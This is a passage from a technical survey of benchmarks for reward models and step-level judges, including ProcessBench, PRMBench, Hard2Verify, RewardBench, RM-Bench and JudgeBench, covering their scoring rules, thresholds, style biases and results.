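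However, as with VLRMBench, planted errors may differ from those that policies make unprompted. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) make this objection to PRMBench in *Hard2Verify*, a later benchmark of olympiad proofs. PRMBench also has roughly equal numbers of each kind of error, so its average is a poor guide to how a judge would do on the mix found in practice. But natural errors become outdated. Those in ProcessBench come from 2024 models, and stronger policies probably make subtler mistakes.

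The two kinds of test can give very different results. Skywork-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, both score-only models, score 65.1 and 65.5 on PRMBench but 42.1 and 73.5 on ProcessBench. Harder problems do not explain the whole gap, because it is still 24 points on the MATH part of ProcessBench, which has the same kind of problem as PRMBench. Some of the gap may come from differences in the scoring rules. Still, a developer who used only PRMBench would have thought the two models equally good.

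### What best-of-N hides

Before ProcessBench, developers mostly tested step-scoring models with best-of-N. Zhang and colleagues argue that this pushed the models from judging steps towards judging answers, which they call a process-to-outcome shift.

As evidence, Zhang and colleagues looked at which step each reward model scored lowest. They sampled solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and had several reward models score every step. For four of them (Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and both versions of EurusPRM), the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. If the lowest score fell at random in an eight-step solution, it would be on the final step 12.5% of the time. The share was much lower for the two models that Zhang and colleagues had trained themselves.

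The lowest score matters because solutions are often ranked by multiplying their step scores. A reward model could give every intermediate step 0.9 without checking it, then give the last step 0.9 if the answer looks right and 0.1 if it looks wrong. A five-step solution would get 0.59 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. This model would do well at best-of-N, but it could not find any errors before the last step.

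Something close to this happens with real models. The table gives best-of-8 results and ProcessBench scores as Zhang and colleagues report them.

| Reward model | Built to judge | Best-of-8 | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Steps | 69.3% | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | Whole answers | 68.9% | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Steps | 67.6% | 73.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Steps | 64.8% | 42.1 |
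| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Steps | 64.2% | 31.5 |

The two 72B models are almost equal at picking answers, but one is twice as good at finding errors. The outcome model locates errors better than Math-Shepherd, although only Math-Shepherd was designed to do this.

Best-of-N also rewards judges for choosing solutions that reach the right answer through flawed working. A judge that correctly marks such a solution down may choose one with a wrong answer instead and lose the point. ProcessBench has 521 solutions with flawed working and a right answer. Among those from Omni-MATH, Math-Shepherd located the error in 14.7% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B in 64.5%.

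Song and colleagues compared the two kinds of result for seven reward models and found a rank correlation of −0.05, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Seven models is a small sample, and their best-of-8 results span only 2.4 points, so their order on that test is partly noise. This noise is also a problem for anyone using best-of-N to compare judges.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* found an even smaller difference at best-of-8 between Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 60.4% and 60.6% despite being 42 points apart on ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues had measured a gap of 3.4 points. The most likely reason the results differ is that Zhang and colleagues multiplied the step scores, while the later paper used only the last score, which suits Math-Shepherd, though the problem sets also differed.

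The later paper concludes that a reward model can be useful without locating errors perfectly. That seems right for picking answers, but less so for revising them.

It is less clear that tuning for best-of-N caused the shift. Zhang and colleagues did not train one model in two ways and compare where its lowest scores fell. They compared finished models that differed in their training data and much else. Three of the four models with high shares were also trained on labels that came from final answers.

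### How labels from sampled continuations contribute

Math-Shepherd learned from step labels estimated by sampling continuations, and the EurusPRM models learned from labels on whole solutions, so neither used direct judgements of individual steps.

When step labels come from sampled continuations, the label on the final step mostly reflects whether the answer is correct, since almost nothing is left to complete. Labels on earlier steps depend more on the completing model and are noisier. A reward model trained on such data therefore gets its clearest training signal at the end of the solution, which probably encourages it to delay judgement until the answer appears.

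Zhang and colleagues' results on easy and hard problems fit this account of the noise. Their model trained on sampled labels beat the one trained on human labels on GSM8K, 74.0 to 68.2, but lost on Omni-MATH, 19.8 to 44.3. On easy problems, a capable model that starts from a correct step nearly always reaches the right answer, so the label is usually right. On olympiad problems, it often fails even from a correct step, and the reward model learns to reject correct steps. The model trained on sampled labels accepted only 54.4% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 86.3% for the model trained on human labels.

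*The Weakest Link Tells It All* reports a more extreme case from a preliminary experiment, in which a model was trained only on whether the final answer was right. The model gave an error probability after each step, and the highest of these was its prediction for the whole solution. It soon made meaningful predictions only after the last step and gave a trivial value everywhere else. The last prediction, which was based on the entire solution, was enough to match the training label, so training didn't require the earlier ones to be accurate. To address this, the paper replaces the maximum with a weighted sum in which every step has some influence.

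Showing the right answer to a judge that labels steps may cause a similar drift. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a language model label solutions when it could see the reference answer. They report that it marked flawed steps as correct when the final answer was right, and sound steps as incorrect when the final answer was wrong. A reward model trained on those labels scored 66.4 on ProcessBench, compared with 67.5 for one trained on majority votes over 16 checks made without the answer. The difference is small, so this anchoring may not do much harm. ProcessBench's annotators also had reference solutions, yet they found errors in half of the Omni-MATH solutions that ended in the right answer.

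To get better labels without paying people, Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which sampling and a language model agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the solutions remained, and a model trained on them roughly matched one trained on the language model's labels for the full set. They used the same filter for their released models, which score 73.5 and 78.3.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, skip most of the sampling. They measure how much a step $s_i$ raises a model's probability of the correct answer $A$ to question $q$, compared with its effect on $M$ wrong answers $\tilde{A}_m$:

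$$r_i = \log\frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

On PRMBench, a reward model trained on these labels scored 58.8, while one trained on sampled labels for the same solutions scored 38.8. Labelling also took 84% less time. But the method still works backwards from the answer. In the shirt problem, the false step "80 minus 30 is 60" makes the correct total of 66 more likely, so that step would probably get a good label.

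### Score-only models against prompted critics

When ProcessBench came out, general models prompted to criticise a solution scored well above the open score-only models. GPT-4o scored 61.9, while the open score-only models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored between 26.6 and 42.1. Their own score-only model, trained on human labels, scored 56.5. A month later, the two models from Zhang and colleagues scored higher than GPT-4o but lower than o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, which scored 87.9.

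Later work has mostly tried to do without human labels. Rahman and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter generative model scored 67.5, ahead of GPT-4o but behind the score-only Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which is half its size. A version that explained its verdict on each step scored slightly lower, at 65.7. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used neither step labels nor known answers. Its model averaged about 48, compared with about 37 for a judge built on the same base model.

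How a critic is run can matter as much as which critic is used. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model, scored 71.5 when Zheng and colleagues took a majority vote over eight attempts. With a single attempt, in which it always chose the most probable next word, it averaged 49.1. GPT-4o, which had only one attempt, scored between the two, so QwQ ranks above it only with the vote. The vote may not explain the whole difference between QwQ's scores, since the single attempt also used a different way of choosing words.

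### Harder proofs

Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, so a judge can do part of the task by solving the problem and comparing answers. This helps less with proofs. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from recent contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve them. They kept 200 solutions, 78.5% of which answer open-ended questions. Fifty-two annotators labelled all 1,860 steps, spending about 90 minutes on the first pass through a solution, and three rounds of review followed.

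The rules are stricter than in ProcessBench. A step counts as wrong if it relies on an earlier wrong step, even when its own logic is fine, or if it uses a theorem whose conditions aren't met. Judging by the published percentages, only 42 of the 200 solutions appear to be entirely sound, so misjudging one of them lowers accuracy on sound solutions by 2.4 percentage points.

Five models with scores on both benchmarks show how much harder the new test is. All figures are first-error F1.

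| Judge | Type | ProcessBench | Omni-MATH part only | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Score-only | 78.3 | 71.1 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Score-only | 73.5 | 66.3 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted critic | 61.2 | 52.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompted critic | 58.0 | 43.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Score-only | 42.1 | 21.0 | 8.4 |

Llama-3.3-70B passed all but one of the sound solutions and located the error in about two of the 158 flawed ones. In practice, it acted like a judge that never reports an error. Pandit and colleagues also found that the weaker critics approved nearly every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved an equality for a single input and then treated it as true in general, and a critic from ByteDance approved the step.

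Harder problems, stricter labels and solutions from stronger models could all have contributed to the drop. Solver strength does seem to have contributed, since judges caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors more easily than those of the two stronger solvers. The Qwen reward models may also have had an advantage on ProcessBench, where Qwen models wrote many of the solutions.

Newer critics did much better. GPT-5 scored 69.7, the open-weight gpt-oss-120B 60.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5. The score-only models in the test were mostly older and smaller than the critics, so this is not a fair comparison of the two types. A solution has about nine steps on average, so a judge picking at random among the steps and "no error" would score around 10. Pandit and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe scores below 50 as worse than random guessing.

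GPT-5's results also show that outcome and process judgement can differ widely on the same solutions. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 to label every step, it flagged at least one step in 93.7% of the flawed solutions. When they asked for the first wrong step, it named the right one in 62.7%. Taking the first error from the step-by-step labels, instead of asking for it directly, raised GPT-5's F1 from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8. It lowered the ByteDance critic's from 45.2 to 33.6, so neither method was better for all three models.

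Longer reasoning helped too. When labelling every step, gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting and 74.6 at its highest. Voting over many short attempts barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

### Choosing the threshold

Unlike a critic, which identifies a step directly, a score-only model gives each step a number, so the evaluator has to choose the score below which a step counts as an error. If a model scores four steps 0.92, 0.61, 0.35 and 0.80, the first error is step 3 with a threshold of 0.5 and step 2 with a threshold of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.3, no step counts as an error.

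Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold for the Skywork models that gave the best F1 on GSM8K, then used it for all four parts. This gave the models a small advantage on GSM8K, where the threshold had in effect been fitted to the test, and a disadvantage on the harder parts. Choosing a new threshold for each part raised Skywork-PRM-7B's score on OlympiadBench from 22.9 to 27.1, but it raised the model's overall average by less than two points, which would still have left it far behind GPT-4o.

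The threshold is a bigger worry in Hard2Verify. Pandit and colleagues tuned it for each score-only model on 100 of the benchmark's own 200 solutions, and report that results can vary considerably with the choice. The published percentages suggest that they then scored most of these models on only 100 solutions, 18 of them sound, but scored the critics on all 200. They do not say whether these were the same 100 solutions used for tuning. If they were, the score-only results are inflated. The score-only models still did worse than the best critics, so the main comparison probably stands, but small differences among the score-only models mean little.

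Thresholds may also account for some of Lee and colleagues' reported gain. Results for their two sets of labels differ by 20 points on PRMBench but are almost equal on AUC (0.759 and 0.765), which measures how well scores separate good steps from bad ones without a threshold. A reward model can rank good steps above bad ones and still do poorly because its threshold is in the wrong place. Anyone reusing a published model should therefore set the threshold on separate labelled solutions that resemble their own.

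### Outside mathematics

Labelled steps are scarcer outside mathematics. MR-Ben, a 2024 benchmark with 5,975 human-labelled cases, draws on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many fields. Song and colleagues built an extension, PRMBench-STEM, for other scientific subjects, and VLRMBench's step tasks include errors in describing images. Most labelled steps are in mathematics because people can usually agree on whether a mathematical step follows. In a medical or legal argument, two experts may accept the same conclusion but disagree about which step was weak, and a first-error test requires them to identify the same step.

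## Tests built on ranked answers

A ranking test only requires experts to agree on which finished answer is better, so it can also cover chat, safety and writing. Since 2024, researchers have redesigned these tests several times, mostly because judges could often pick the better answer without noticing what made it better.

### Pairs written by different models

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four sections, plus some older preference sets that count at half weight. In many of its chat pairs, a strong model wrote the better answer and a much weaker one wrote the worse, as in the subset that pairs GPT-4 Turbo with Alpaca 7B. This is an easy way to get pairs with a clear winner, but two such models differ in much more than accuracy. The stronger one often writes longer answers with more headings and lists, so a judge can pick the right answer by its style. The mathematics pairs have a similar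 flaw, because people wrote the reference answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones.

The early scores fit this explanation. Lambert and colleagues report that FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, a score-only model, was correct on 99.4% of the pairs in the Chat section but only 65.1% in the Chat Hard section, which includes polished answers to a slightly different question from the one asked.

### Separating style from content

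*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem with three answers about Schrödinger's cat. A score-only model gave 4.48 to the correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to a wrong answer that differed only in saying "entanglement" instead of "superposition". It gave 4.66 to a third version that kept the error and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the correct answer a 50.2% chance of beating the short wrong answer and a 45.5% chance of beating the long one.

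RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, and for most of them GPT-4o wrote both answers. For chat, Liu, Yao and colleagues manipulated it into adding factual errors, which people then checked. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. They then had GPT-4o produce each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every version of the good answer with every version of the bad one gives nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

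- **Easy:** the good answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** both answers have the same style.
- **Hard:** the bad answer has the more elaborate style.

A judge that always preferred the more elaborate answer would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones. Some real judges have a strong preference for elaborate answers.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
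|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |

Skywork had the best average of the nearly 40 models tested, yet it did worse than chance on the hard comparisons, scoring 28.4% on those in mathematics. The last two models have almost the same average but opposite biases, since SOLAR does better when the good answer is the plainer one. A high hard score may therefore reflect a bias toward short answers, so the gap between the easy and hard scores is a better sign of style bias than the hard score alone.

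The control for style is incomplete. For harmful requests, the good answer is a refusal by GPT-4o and the bad one comes from a different, uncensored model. In the chat section, detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) and detailed right ones average 351, so length still differs a little within a style.

### Pairs that differ in correctness

For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) also took both answers from one model, but chose much harder questions. They had GPT-4o answer college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems several times each, and kept only the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Their theory was that a model that cannot answer a question reliably will also struggle to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. After a second model removed answers that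 the automatic checker had rejected only because of their format, 350 pairs remained.

Prompted judges see each pair twice, with the order swapped. If a judge changes its answer, Tan and colleagues count the pair as wrong. This penalises judges that favour a position, but it also lowers the chance level. A judge choosing at random each time would be right both times on 25% of pairs, and one that always chose the first answer would score 0%. Tan and colleagues nevertheless compare every judge with a 50% baseline. That baseline is right for score-only models, which score each answer separately and so are unaffected by order. A fine-tuned judge that scores 35% may therefore be doing better than guessing, and comparisons between judges and score-only models favour the score-only models.

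GPT-4o scored 56.6%, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet and the best score-only model in the original test both scored 64.3%. Models that reason at length did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest, where it got all 42 programming pairs right. Four of the five score-only models got exactly half of those pairs right.

A test set whose answers all come from one model is biased against that model, and so is a poor test of it. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude-3.5-Sonnet's answers, Claude's accuracy fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%.

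Skill at judging these pairs is also closely related to skill at solving the problems. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude-3.5-Sonnet's two figures were within half a point of each other. The gaps were larger in some subjects. Claude solved 88.1% of the programming problems but judged only 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o scored 16 points higher at judging mathematics than at solving it.

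### One good answer among four

RewardBench's team replaced it in June 2025 with *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which has 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them are unpublished requests that people had sent to chatbots. Earlier benchmarks mostly borrowed prompts from tests of the policies themselves, which makes it hard to know whether a reward model judges well in general or has only seen similar material.

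For most prompts the judge has to pick one good answer from four. The six sections are:

- **Factuality (475 prompts):** the bad answers contain factual errors, often deep in the text.
- **Precise instructions (160):** the bad answers break a checkable rule, such as "Answer without the letter u".
- **Mathematics (183):** the bad answers reach the wrong result.
- **Safety (450):** the judge must prefer the answer that complies or refuses appropriately.
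- **Focus (495):** the bad answers respond to a slightly different question.
- **Ties (102):** several answers are equally good.

#### What the extra answers do to the arithmetic

Picking at random from four answers is right 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a pair, which leaves more room between guessing and a perfect score. The task is also harder, because the judge must rate the good answer above all three bad ones. If its errors are independent, a judge that is right on 90% of pairs would pick the good answer about 73% of the time, since $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

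Errors are rarely independent, however, because all three comparisons involve the same good answer. A judge that scores at random gets half of its pairs right, so if its errors were independent, it would pick the good answer 12.5% of the time (0.5 cubed). It actually does so 25% of the time, because a good answer that happens to get a high score will probably beat all three of the others.

Pairwise accuracy limits best-of-four accuracy but doesn't determine it. Over 100 questions with three comparisons each, a judge that is right on 90% of pairs makes 30 errors. It gets 70 questions right if every error falls on a different question, and 90 if the errors fall three to a question.

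Models that did well on RewardBench score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2, and the change from pairs of answers to sets of four probably explains a good part of the drop. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, for example, fell from 95.1% to 76.5%. If its errors were independent, its 95.1% on pairs would become 86% on sets of four, even if the questions were no harder.

#### Scoring ties

"Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a reward model should score them about equally. The Ties section checks whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. In an invented example, a model gives red 5.0, green 4.6 and pink 3.0. The right answers differ by 0.4 and the lower one leads pink by 1.6, so the model passes both checks. If green got 3.2 instead, the order would still be correct,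 but the model would fail the second check because the spread of 1.8 would exceed the lead of 0.2. In training, such scores would push the policy towards always answering "red" more strongly than they would push it away from "pink", a problem that a test with only one right answer per question cannot detect.

#### Many writers or one

RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 models because Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on, so a benchmark with answers from only one model would favour some reward models over others. Using many models seems to bring back the problem of style. In the section on precise instructions, they took all four answers to each prompt from a single model, because a well-written answer that broke the rule might otherwise have deserved to win. For factuality, they tried both methods and found no clear difference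 in difficulty, with scores that correlated above 0.85. Style cues therefore probably matter less there than in the original chat pairs, although nobody has checked this for every section.

#### Scores by section

| Judge | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Factuality | Focus | Safety | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 77.6 | 66.3 | 84.6 | 98.4 | 96.7 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
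| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 | 54.4 | 87.2 | 96.8 | 91.3 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8 | 61.9 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74.9 | 41.9 | 82.7 | 86.2 | 89.5 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

The overall score is a plain average of the six sections, so each prompt on precise instructions counts about three times as much as one on focus. The average also hides large differences between sections. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 12 points ahead of Skywork on mathematics and 18 points behind on focus, so a developer who wants a judge for mathematics should not choose by the overall score.

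### When the better answer depends on who is asking

All these tests assume that one answer is better for everyone, or that several are equally good. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) makes the user's preference part of the question. Language models wrote four answers to each of 1,097 prompts, varying in how formal, concise, technical, objective and structured they were. Another model then compared the four answers and wrote a new prompt for each, worded so that only that answer would suit. For example, a request to define armed robbery became a request for a precise legal definition in one version, and for something to tell teenagers at a safety workshop in another. The judge therefore has to pick the answer whose style fits the prompt, whereas in RM-Bench style is a distraction.

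The best of 24 judges picked the suitable answer 49.3% of the time, against a chance level of 25%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B picked the suitable answer in 69.97% of pairs and 49.16% of sets of four. If its errors were independent, it would have been right on about 34% of the sets of four, so its errors cluster on certain questions.

Zhou and Li also wrote each prompt in three ways and checked whether the judge ranked the four answers in the same order every time. Skywork kept the same order for 58% of prompts. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model asked to write out a complete ranking, had almost the same accuracy but kept its order for only 16%. Accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference. Consistency is not enough either, since a judge that ignored the user's preference would always give the same order but pick the right answer only 25% of the time.

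Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and people checked only a fifth of the data. Some of the errors may therefore result from doubtful labels, and real users may express their preferences less clearly than these prompts do.

### Long answers

Most of these benchmarks use answers of at most a few hundred tokens. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), Huang, He and colleagues collected answers that average about 3,000 tokens, with the longest above 36,000. In four sections, the judge picks one answer from four. The fifth, on mathematics, uses pairs because it was hard to find three wrong answers for every right one. The overall score therefore combines four sections where random guessing would average 25% with one where it would average 50%.

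The top three judges scored within half a point of each other, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B at 74.9, GPT-4.1 at 74.6 and Claude Opus 4 at 74.4. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.2% while most models that output only a score stayed near 70%, so writing out the reasoning seems to help.

The sets built by Huang and colleagues have the same weakness as the first RewardBench pairs, because most winning answers come from large commercial models and most losing ones from smaller models. In the question-answering section, the winners are also 44% longer on average. Huang and colleagues reply that detail is a merit in a long answer, which is fair, but the benchmark can't show whether a judge rewards useful detail or length. Language models also produced the labels outside mathematics, with GPT-4o scoring the answers against a list of criteria and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirming the winners.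 When GPT-4o later had to pick the best of four answers directly, it agreed with those labels on only 46.5% to 59.6% of the questions, depending on the section.

The form of the reply strongly affected the score. Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored 69.0 when it chose among the answers and 29.2 when it rated each one separately. The gap arose largely because it often gave several answers the same rating, and Huang and colleagues count a tie for first place as an error. Malik and colleagues give partial credit for such ties in RewardBench 2, so ties lower a judge's score less there.

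In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether the position of an error matters. They generated answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and inserted false or harmful statements at different points, with harmless statements at the same points in the good version. GPT-4o did worse as answers grew longer, even though the number of inserted errors grew in proportion, and it did worst on errors in the middle. A score-only Skywork model handled longer answers better and did best on errors near the end. They tested only these two models, so it is unclear whether the difference holds for the two types of model in general.

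### Where the scores no longer separate judges

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested many reward models on the same benchmarks. The results for five of these models show that a high RewardBench score now means little.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 95.0 | 72.5 | 71.0 | 64.2 |
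| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 78.2 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 56.3 | 72.1 | 64.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 |

The smallest model scores ten points lower than LDL-Reward on RewardBench but higher on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on other benchmarks did not reliably rise. One likely cause is that developers trained their models on material similar to RewardBench's. Tan and colleagues point out that the source of RewardBench's mathematics pairs is now common training data, and that the best models reach 97% on its reasoning sections.

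Malik and colleagues, by contrast, found a correlation of 0.97 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The results are compatible because their 17 models included some deliberately trained on reversed preferences, which scored as low as 6 on RewardBench 2. Almost any test can separate broken reward models from good ones, and RewardBench still does, but it is no longer much use for choosing among good models.

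Models are also close to the maximum score on parts of the newer tests. Many score-only models exceed 95% on the Focus section of RewardBench 2, and several do so on Safety. Models still have plenty of room to improve on the section on precise instructions, but it has only 160 prompts, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points. JudgeBench's overall scores have a standard error of more than 2 points, so o3-mini's 76.6% at its middle setting is not clearly better than the 75.4% of o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model.

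Published scores for the same model can also differ. Malik and colleagues report 84.1 on RewardBench 2 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, while Huang and colleagues report 74.5. The newest judges in these comparisons date from 2025, so current models probably do better, especially on JudgeBench, where longer reasoning already helped. None of these tests measures whether a higher score leads to a better policy after training.

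### What a ranking leaves out

One RewardBench 2 question asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The good answer is an acute scalene triangle. All three bad answers call it obtuse, and two of them state that 80° is greater than 90°. A judge could earn the same point by finding that false statement, by working out the answer itself and looking for a match, or, if it sees all four answers together, by guessing that the odd one out is right.

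The benchmark records only which answer should win, not where or why the others fail, and more answers, harder questions or better control of style would not change this. A prompted judge may explain its choice, but a ranking test does not score the explanation. A wrong verdict is also hard to interpret, since the judge may have missed the error or noticed it and given it too little weight. Even in the experiment with inserted errors, where Huang and colleagues knew where each error was, the judge only had to prefer the clean answer, not point to the false statement.

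## Tests that check the reasons behind a verdict

Grading a judge's explanation is harder than grading its verdict, because two people may describe the same fault in different words. One early benchmark avoided the problem by not grading the text at all. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *CriticBench*, had 17 models criticise about 3,800 answers to questions in mathematics, coding, common sense and other areas. They scored each model on whether it called the wrong answers wrong, using F1, and on whether it could then correct them. GPT-4 scored 86.0 at spotting wrong answers after seeing worked examples, against 50.8 for guessing. A critic that rejected a wrong answer for an invented reason would have scored just as well. (*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) had already introduced a different benchmark called CriticBench.)

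*CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) grades the text of the critique itself. GPT-4 drafted a reference critique for each answer, and people corrected it. GPT-4 then compared each model's critique with the reference and marked it from 1 to 10, with the reference set at 8. In one check, GPT-4's marks had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human marks, compared with 0.79 for a typical human annotator. Without the reference, the correlation fell to 0.47. But a single mark doesn't show which faults the critic found. GPT-4 also scored well above the other models in the main results, which is hard to interpret because it had drafted the references and given the marks.

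### Rationale consistency

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) count individual reasons instead. They started from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators compared pairs of answers and explained their preferences. GPT-5 split the comments on each pair into separate points and dropped vague remarks, duplicates and contradictions. Wang and colleagues kept pairs with three to seven points, leaving 1,000 pairs with an average of 4.4 points each. They checked 93 by hand and found that the points matched the original comments.

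The judge lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model compares the judge's list with the human one and marks how fully the judge covered each human reason, from 0 to 1. A remark that an answer is illogical, with no mention of where, gets 0. For $N$ comparisons, where $H_k$ is the list of human reasons for comparison $k$ and $s_{ij}$ is the mark for human reason $i$ against the judge's reason $j$, rationale consistency is

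$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|H_k|}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Here $\pi$ pairs the two lists so that each reason appears at most once, and the formula uses the pairing with the highest total. The result is a form of recall, the average share of human reasons that the judge also gave. One-to-one pairing stops a broad remark such as "A ignores the instructions" from earning credit for three separate broken instructions. Wang and colleagues also have every judge give the same number of reasons, for example five, so that a judge cannot raise its score by giving a longer list. With a limit of five, a judge can score at most 71% on a response pair with seven human reasons.

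In the paper's main example, a user wants adverts for a game called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance" and a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred answer B and gave four reasons:

- A never mentions the name "Tips".
- A uses hashtags, which don't suit an advert.
- A's adverts are longer than 100 characters.
- B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, so pairwise accuracy would give both full marks. Among other things, o3 criticised A for breaking the length limit and omitting the name, and B for leaving out "in advance". It matched three of the four human reasons and scored 75%. o3-mini praised B's emoji, clear labels and heading, which promises adverts under 100 characters. It criticised A for not mentioning a character count, but apparently never counted the characters. The first advert in A has 119, including its hashtags.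 o3-mini matched none of the four reasons and scored 0%.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Rationale consistency mostly rose with verdict accuracy, but it differed widely between some models with similar accuracy. o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower than o3's, and Gemini 3 Flash's was well below Gemini 3 Pro's.

A judge that names two of five human reasons scores 0.4 on that pair, but one of those two may have been decisive. The formula also averages over all comparisons, including those with a wrong verdict. An overall score of 0.4 therefore does not mean that 60% of correct verdicts had bad reasons. A good score is hard to define without knowing how many of the same points a second group of annotators would list.

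Two checks suggest that the scores are at least stable. Wang and colleagues repeated the matching with DeepSeek-R1 instead of a Qwen model, and the two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.983). They then built a second test from 207 pairs of creative writing, with different annotators. The ranking of models was similar (rank correlation 0.85), although Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to first place. Neither check shows that the human lists are complete, since both matching models worked from the same lists.

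Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that has different goals from its developers' but behaves well in training so that they won't change it. The two works they cite for the term, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) and *Scheming AIs* (2023), are about this strategic behaviour, but o3-mini's remarks about emoji are not evidence of a hidden goal.

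### Spurious correctness and the fidelity score

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the more neutral term "spurious correctness". Its check is also simpler, because each explanation either passes or fails. Google's Gemini-3-Pro picks out the factors that decided the comparison from a reference explanation, then checks whether the judge identified them. An explanation fails if it is vague, misses the main fault or invents one.

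In one illustration, a user feels terrible after freezing during a presentation. Answer A is sympathetic and gives its advice as a bulleted list, while answer B lectures the user about the amygdala. A judge that picks A because bullets are easy to scan reaches the right verdict but misses that only A is kind.

Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts whose explanations fail the check. The fidelity score is the share of all comparisons in which the verdict is correct and the explanation passes, so

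$$\text{fidelity score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

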